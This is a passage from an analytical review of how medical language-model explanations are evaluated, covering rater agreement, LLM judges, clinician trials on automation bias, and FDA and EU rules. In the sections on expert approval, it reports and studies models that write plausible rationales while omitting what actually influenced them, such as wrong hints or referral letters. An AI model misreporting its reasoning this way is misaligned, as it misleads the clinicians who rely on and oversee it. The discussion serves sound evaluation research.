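In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain why patients with kidney stones had long hospital stays. They used two prompts, one with the full discharge note and one that also listed the note's keywords. Three specialists, who did not know which prompt had produced each explanation, rated explanations for ten patients from 1 to 5.

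| | Full note | Full note and keywords | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 2.73 | 3.11 | 0.38 |
| Specialist 2 | 1.55 | 3.00 | 1.45 |
| Specialist 3 | 3.45 | 3.33 | −0.12 |
| Average | 2.58 | 3.15 | 0.57 |

Most of this improvement comes from Specialist 2, although Miok and colleagues describe it as moderate but consistent. For the other two specialists, the average difference between the prompts is only 0.13, and Specialist 3 slightly preferred the explanations without keywords.

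The averages are also puzzling because ten whole-number scores can't average 2.73 or 3.11. Eleven scores for one prompt and nine for the other would fit, but then the comparison was not fully paired. The specialists read short summaries that another language model had made from the explanations and keywords, so their scores partly reflect the summaries.

### Why experts agree in some studies and not in others

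Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, found almost no agreement between clinicians on individual explanations. The models they explained use intensive care measurements to predict outcomes such as death, and are not language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the output of two explanation methods into prose: integrated gradients and a new method that groups measurements into clinical concepts. Four specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, compared the two texts for 50 patients.

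| Criterion | Majority preferred the new method | Majority preferred integrated gradients | Tie | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Actionability (use in deciding what to do next) | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

"Faithfulness" here meant that the text matched the output of the explanation method. One specialist called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie on this criterion, while another never used ties.

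Yeo and colleagues report that when two specialists both expressed a preference on clinical concepts, they agreed 68% of the time. But all four specialists leaned towards the new method, and given how often each chose it, they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance. Their votes are therefore reasonable evidence that clinicians prefer the new method on average, but not evidence of which text is better for a particular patient.

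Even the average preference may depend on wording. In a follow-up on the same predictions, with GPT-4o as the judge, the new method's lead over integrated gradients fell from 33–15 to 24–23 when the short names it gives its concepts were removed. Integrated gradients won 39–11 when a language model first grouped its scores into concepts for each patient.

Other studies report much higher agreement, partly because their raters had an easier task. In Liao and colleagues' audit, for example, all five reviewers gave the same verdict on 77% of the combinations of findings. Each item was one narrow question with three possible verdicts, whereas there may be no single right answer to which of two competent paragraphs is more useful.

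The size of the unit being judged and the rubric also matter. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models as judges, describes a project in which three clinicians checked 13,290 statements about hospital stays against the patients' records. They agreed on 88.5% of the single claims taken from text written by a language model, but on only 66.6% of the sentences taken from text written by clinicians. The two sets differed in both unit and writer, so the smaller unit may not explain the whole difference. The checking took 1,618 hours, or more than seven minutes of clinicians' time per statement.

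The way researchers report agreement can also make it look higher. In another study in the review, at least two of three experts agreed on 95.8% of ratings, but some of the scales had only two labels, so at least two of three raters will always agree on them. All three agreed on 66.3%, and chance-corrected agreement was modest because the serious labels were rare.

Replacing unusually strict or lenient raters may not reduce disagreement much. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzed HealthBench, a large dataset for testing medical answers against written criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in their overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, while 81.8% remained at the level of individual cases. That 81.8% includes both different views of a particular case and the random variation a physician would show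 when judging the same case twice.

A low kappa can mean that the rubric is vague, that the items are too similar, or that several answers are defensible. To find out which, an evaluator can have the same raters score the same explanations again with a more specific rubric. If agreement stays low, reporting the range of expert opinion is better than presenting one adjudicated answer as correct.

### Physicians and lay readers

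Afolabi and colleagues also compared how five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 30 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit. The raters did not know which model wrote which answer.

| Average score from 1 to 5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
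| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians rated GPT-5's answers the most accurate and complete, but the lay people found them the hardest to understand. Among GPT-5's answers, those the physicians rated more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for lay people to follow, so ease of reading is a poor sign of medical quality.

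The ICC was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay people. These values measure the reliability of each panel's average score. The standard conversion gives a much lower ICC for a single rater, about 0.16 for a physician and 0.09 for a lay person. A developer who asks one doctor to score some answers should expect another doctor to score them quite differently.

Afolabi and colleagues present the physicians' ratings as an assessment of faithfulness, but the physicians scored logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, none of which measures what influenced the model. The prompt also asked for a concise answer and did not ask for the reasons behind it.

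### Language models as judges

A language model can apply a rubric much faster than a clinician. In one study that Genovese and colleagues describe, a model took 22 seconds to evaluate a summary of a patient's record, while physicians took about 10 minutes. The model's scores agreed well with the physicians' scores (intraclass correlation coefficient 0.82).

Agreement depends on the criterion. In the study where three experts labeled each answer, five open models matched the experts' labels with these average accuracies:

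| Criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grammar | 99.0% |
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 97.6% |
| Likelihood of harm | 78.6% |
| Missing content | 68.2% |
| Empathy | 48.6% |

The judges scored well partly because serious problems were rare, so even a judge that approved every answer would have scored well. The researchers therefore wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the scientific consensus, and the judges flagged almost all of them. The result for missing content is more concerning, because an omission can make an otherwise accurate rationale misleading.

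A detailed rubric helps a model judge score more accurately. In another study from the review, GPT-4o's average error on a scale from 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 with a simple prompt to 0.94 with examples and 0.62 with specific scoring guidelines. But a judge with a rubric may still fail to distinguish between explanations. In the fertility study, GPT-4o gave almost every rationale a 4 on each criterion, so a developer who relied on its scores would have concluded that the choice of examples made no difference.

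The choice of judge also affects the result. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared grader models on pairs of answers, one original and one with invented content added. GPT-4.1 and Gemini gave significantly different results, though the criteria and the rest of the grading process were the same. Judges can also favor text that resembles their own. Genovese and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a GPT-4 judge consistently scored GPT-3.5 summaries above human-written ones, even when people preferred the latter.

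An evaluator should therefore test a judge on rationales with known faults, including omissions.

### What expert approval can establish

Suppose two models receive the invented case together with a referral letter that suggests embolism. One model answers "embolism" because of the swollen leg, and the other because of the letter. Both explain their answer by writing that the swollen leg and the sharp pain suggest a clot, and that the absence of fever counts against pneumonia.

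An expert can confirm that the findings are in the record and that each one points in the stated direction. But the two models' rationales are identical, so the expert has no basis for scoring them differently, although only one is faithful. More raters, a better rubric or a higher kappa would give a better measure of medical soundness, but the raters still couldn't see how the models differ.

Reading a rationale can sometimes expose a problem, such as when it argues for pneumonia but the model's answer is embolism. A rationale without such a contradiction may still be unfaithful. Physicians in Afolabi and colleagues' study gave GPT-5 their best ratings, but in the study's hint test it never acknowledged the wrong hints that changed most of its answers. The two tests used different questions, but together they show that a model can write answers experts approve of while leaving out what influenced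 it.

#### Does the origin of a sound argument matter?

One reply is that a reader can rely on a sound argument wherever it came from. Mathematicians accept a proof after checking its steps, and don't need to know how its author thought of it. On this view, a clinician who has checked a rationale can act on it even if the model reached its answer in some other way.

A rationale can show that a recommendation is sound when the reader can check every premise, the conclusion follows, and the rationale omits nothing that would change the decision. Suppose a model recommends 300 mg of a drug for a child because the child weighs 20 kg and the guideline dose is 15 mg per kilogram. A clinician can check the weight, the guideline and the multiplication. If nothing else affects the dose, the recommendation is sound, even if the model copied the number from a similar case.

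The condition about omissions is the hardest to meet. If the child has kidney disease, the safe dose may be lower, even though every statement in the rationale is still true. A new fact can overturn a diagnosis or a treatment decision, unlike a valid proof. In the earlier example of the old knee injury, the patient's leg was swollen and swelling can be a sign of a clot, but the injury explained the swelling.

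A clinician can look for omissions by reading the whole record, but this repeats much of the diagnostic work. Some premises are also hard to check. For example, "This pattern is typical of embolism" is a claim about how often the pattern occurs in different diseases, and a reader may accept it only because it sounds familiar.

A model that follows a wrong suggestion in a referral letter can still cite true findings that favor the suggested diagnosis and omit those that don't. Expert approval of the explanation is then weak evidence that the answer is correct, because experts might approve a well-written case for either the suggested diagnosis or the correct one.

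An evaluator can measure how weak expert acceptance is as evidence that an answer is right by including rationales for wrong answers in the set that experts rate. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and experts accept 90% of its rationales for right answers and 60% of those for wrong ones. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds that the answer is right from 4:1 to 6:1, and the probability from 80% to about 86%. If experts accepted only 10% of the rationales for wrong answers, the probability would rise to about 97%. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues gave their models the answers accepted as correct, so their ratings can't be used to estimate how often experts accept rationales for wrong answers.

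Even a rationale that meets every condition supports only the answer for that patient. A hospital that plans to use the model on thousands of patients also needs to know what the model's answers depend on. For example, a model that follows referral letters will give right answers with sound rationales as long as the letters are right. Experts who read only those rationales could not tell how the model answers when a letter is wrong.

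## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong answers

Expert ratings show what clinicians think of an explanation, but not whether it helps them notice that the model is wrong. To test this, researchers give clinicians a mix of right and wrong advice and record their decisions. They compare accuracy with and without help, and measure how often clinicians follow each kind of advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a suggestion because it comes from an automated system.

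### How average accuracy can mislead

In this invented example, clinicians diagnose 100 patients. The model is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20.

| | No model | Bare answer | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right, of the 80 cases the model gets right | 58 | 64 | 76 |
| Clinicians right, of the 20 cases the model gets wrong | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Clinicians right overall | 70 | 74 | 82 |
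| Wrong advice followed | – | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Clinicians shown the explanation are 8 points more accurate than those shown only the answer, although they follow wrong advice twice as often. The explanation makes them more likely to accept any answer, which raises accuracy because most of the answers are right. If clinicians kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, all three groups (no help, answer only, and answer with explanation) would be equally accurate with a model that was right 57% of the time. With a worse model, clinicians would do best with no help and worst with the explanation.

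Average accuracy reveals even less when the model is very good. If it is right 95% of the time, clinicians can raise the average by at most 5 points, even if they catch every wrong answer.

Researchers usually count wrong advice as followed when the clinician's diagnosis matches the model's. This count can include clinicians who would have made the same mistake without the advice. Researchers can identify these cases by asking clinicians for a diagnosis before showing them the advice.

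### A trial of three formats

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no support. The other three each saw GPT-4's answers in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain-of-thought explanation leading to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

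| Format | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain-of-thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Chain-of-thought also beat the bare answer by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the difference was 7.0 points, and its interval included zero. They conclude that written reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. As a test of that conclusion, the next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model.

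| Model's diagnosis | Model's explanation | Bare answer | List of five | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with chain-of-thought as with the bare answer. Working back from the percentages, they did so in 28 of 92 answers with chain-of-thought (30.4%) and 34 of 120 with the bare answer (28.3%). These samples are so small that, even if every answer were independent, the results would be compatible with chain-of-thought lowering the rate by 10 percentage points or raising it by 14. The trial therefore neither shows nor rules out that chain-of-thought helps radiologists catch errors.

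The gain in accuracy came from cases where the model's advice was correct. The same percentages imply that radiologists gave the model's correct diagnosis in 340 of 460 answers with chain-of-thought (73.9%) and 320 of 480 with the bare answer (66.7%). This 7.2-point difference is as large as the whole difference in accuracy. It arose partly because GPT-4 was right in 16 cases with chain-of-thought and only 15 with the bare answer. If it had been right in 15 with both, the difference would have been about 2.6 points.

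The content of the explanation also seems to have mattered little. Radiologists shown chain-of-thought explanations accepted a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning, a wrong explanation should have made them more doubtful. They may have judged the diagnosis against the scan instead.

Spitzer and colleagues used two analyses to account for the model's different accuracy in each format. In a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, clinicians' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with chain-of-thought as with the answer alone. This suggests that the format itself had some effect, but the same result could occur if chain-of-thought made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice.

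The other analysis kept only cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 77.6% without support, 89.6% with the bare answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with chain-of-thought, and chain-of-thought had no significant effect. The researchers note that this analysis drops cases in which support made more of a difference. It is also a poor test of whether clinicians catch errors, because the list group usually followed wrong advice and could hardly have reached 95.8% if many of the remaining cases had involved a wrong answer.

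#### The ranked list

The trial's clearest warning is that radiologists shown a list of five diagnoses gave the top one in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases where it was wrong. In three of those seven cases, the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Trust in the ranking could explain why radiologists passed over it. Spitzer and colleagues instead suggest that five options look complete and discourage physicians from thinking of others, which can't explain those three cases. The cases with wrong answers also differed between formats, so the list's wrong answers may have been more convincing than those in the other formats.

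The radiologists rated the formats as similarly helpful, even though they followed more wrong advice with the list. A hospital that relied on such ratings would have missed this difference.

#### Rejecting advice is not the same as correcting it

GPT-4 alone, at 80%, was more accurate than any of the four groups. With chain-of-thought, radiologists rejected a wrong diagnosis from the model in 64 answers and a right one in 28. Since this group was less accurate than GPT-4 alone, fewer than 28 of those 64 answers can have contained the correct diagnosis.

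Clinicians also failed to get the full benefit of a good model in an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. An explanation that made clinicians more suspicious of every answer would help them catch more errors, but they would also benefit less from the model's correct answers.

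### When the explanation reveals the fault

In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of models they had deliberately biased. They showed 457 hospital clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The models were image classifiers, not language models, and the explanations highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate before they saw any model output.

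| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, explanations recovered only 2.3 points of accuracy (interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is still possible, but clinicians remained much less accurate than without any model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore reveal a real fault without protecting the patient, because the clinician has to recognize what a highlighted area means and then distrust the prediction.

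Highlighted images may add little even when a model works well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among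 very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

### What clinicians prefer

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and physicians to compare three kinds of explanation for a model that predicted whether a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The three were attributions computed with integrated gradients, counterfactuals showing which measurements would have to change for the patient to fall below the high-risk threshold, and rules listing conditions that were enough to keep the patient above it.

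Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 to +2.

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the predictions" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average changes to the participant's ranking of important features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrased.)

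Attributions came first on every measure, though the differences in trust were small. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see more than one kind of explanation together, and 30 preferred attributions that listed only the few most important features. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers make attributions the main form of explanation.

These results are useful for designing a display, but they can't show which explanation is safest. The model labeled all five patients as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they appeared to be, so a clinician who trusted every prediction would have made no mistakes. In real use, an explanation that raises trust in wrong predictions as much as in right ones would do harm. Brown and colleagues warn that explanations can worsen decisions when the prediction is wrong.

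*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also included only cases in which the advice was correct, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. Such a study can show that explanations make clinicians accept correct advice, but equally persuasive explanations might also make them accept wrong advice.

### Separating the content from the persuasion

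One way to test whether an explanation's content matters is to give clinicians a false one. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the contributions of the features that explained a recommended insulin dose. Experts checked that the shuffled explanations did not happen to describe a plausible patient. Clinicians then chose a dose without AI, with the recommended dose alone, and with both the recommended dose and the shuffled explanation. They were not told that anything was wrong with the explanation.

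If clinicians accept a recommendation as readily with a shuffled explanation as with the real one, they are responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content. The same design would work for the invented case of the breathless patient. One group could read that the model relied on the swollen leg, and another that it relied mainly on the absence of fever. If the explanations are useful, clinicians who know about the patient's old knee injury should doubt the recommendation more in the first group than in the second.

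Another approach is to warn clinicians about doubtful answers without explaining them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The warning had two parts, a general cue showing the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light color for each recommendation based on the average of ratings from three other language models.

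Physicians who saw these two cues with the recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the cues separately, so it can't show which one helped. The overall score combines cases with and without errors, so it doesn't measure how many errors the physicians caught.

This is still one of the more promising results, because the cues direct attention to particular answers instead of making every answer more convincing. But the rating doesn't show how ChatGPT reached its answer, and the three judging models may make the same mistakes. If they all approve a wrong diagnosis, a green light could make it harder for clinicians to catch the error.

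Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose optional ChatGPT recommendations contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free ones.

### Should medicine demand explanations?

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous validation is a better safeguard. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the benefits outweigh the harms.

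Mesinovic and colleagues argue that explainability must be required, though they also call for rigorous validation. They would match the explanation to the risk. A system that writes discharge summaries would need basic traceability, while one that recommends treatment would need a stepwise rationale checked against guidelines. The main argument for requiring explanations is that a clinician who is responsible for a decision must be able to contest the advice behind it.

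Validation can't fully replace a clinician's ability to catch wrong answers. Even if a model was highly accurate in trials, its answer may be wrong for a particular patient, such as one with an old knee injury, and a faithful explanation can give the clinician a specific reason to doubt it.

But the argument works only if the explanation is faithful and the clinician uses it. Jabbour and colleagues' results show that clinicians may fail to act even when an explanation points to the fault. The evidence so far therefore supports Ghassemi and colleagues' view of what can justify putting a system into use. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, and validation could show whether they help in a given system by testing clinicians with and without them.

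### What the rules require

#### The United States

US law since 2016 has excluded some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its reading of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on January 29, 2026. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
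- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that fails a criterion is generally subject to regulation as a device, but it is not banned. Explanations are therefore a condition for exemption from device regulation, not a requirement for all software.

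For the last criterion, the FDA recommends describing in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, what data it relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. Developers should put the most important information first, to avoid overloading the reader. They may instead use another approach that enables independent review.

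Much of this information would help a clinician judge the model in general, as Ghassemi and colleagues would want. The FDA adds that it also helps clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to criteria in a guideline. A program that follows a guideline step by step can easily show this, but a language model may give a rationale that looks the same and doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

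The guidance recognizes automation bias, which includes following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA town hall for industry, officials explained that urgency increases this bias because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the last criterion. A decision about a suspected pulmonary embolism could well be time-critical.

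The FDA guidance treats a prioritized list of diagnoses as support for a clinician's judgment, but a single specific diagnosis normally fails the third criterion. (The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.) In the radiology trial, however, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often with a ranked list than with a single diagnosis, so offering a list doesn't ensure that clinicians consider the alternatives.

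#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices and emergency triage systems. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.

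Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients, rather than clinicians, a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that affect them and of the main elements of those decisions. The right covers uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, but not diagnostic systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

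### Can clinicians carry out the review?

Both sets of rules are based on the assumption that a clinician with the right information can recognize and reject a bad recommendation. The radiology trial offers some support for this, since radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses in both the bare-answer and chain-of-thought groups. But the detailed reasoning made little difference, which suggests that they relied on their own reading of the scan. They also accepted about 30% of wrong answers even though they had no time limit.

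Checking an answer against the evidence itself is very different from relying on the model's account of that evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. A clinician who must search a long record to check a rationale may have little practical chance of contesting it.

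The trials also don't test the rules directly. The Spitzer and Jabbour trials used image-analysis software, which the FDA regulates as a device anyway. Qazi and colleagues used written cases, which are closer to what the exemption covers, but tested accuracy warnings rather than the descriptions of data and validation that the FDA recommends.

Evidence from real consultations is scarce. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies have used static written cases or structured tasks. In a real-world trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier did hardly better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply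 adopt the model's text. But the result could also mean that physicians largely ignored the chatbot, and it doesn't show what would happen if the chatbot's advice were wrong.

Existing evidence does not show that clinicians can reliably do the review that the rules depend on. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their software makes independent review possible. These tests should include wrong answers with convincing explanations, because if all the advice were correct, software could do well even if clinicians never questioned it.

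The trial should also be large enough to detect a change in how often clinicians follow wrong advice. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%, a developer needs about 290 responses to wrong advice in each group. If each clinician sees four wrong answers, that means at least 73 clinicians per group, compared with 23 in the chain-of-thought group of the radiology trial. In practice the developer would need more than 73, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.
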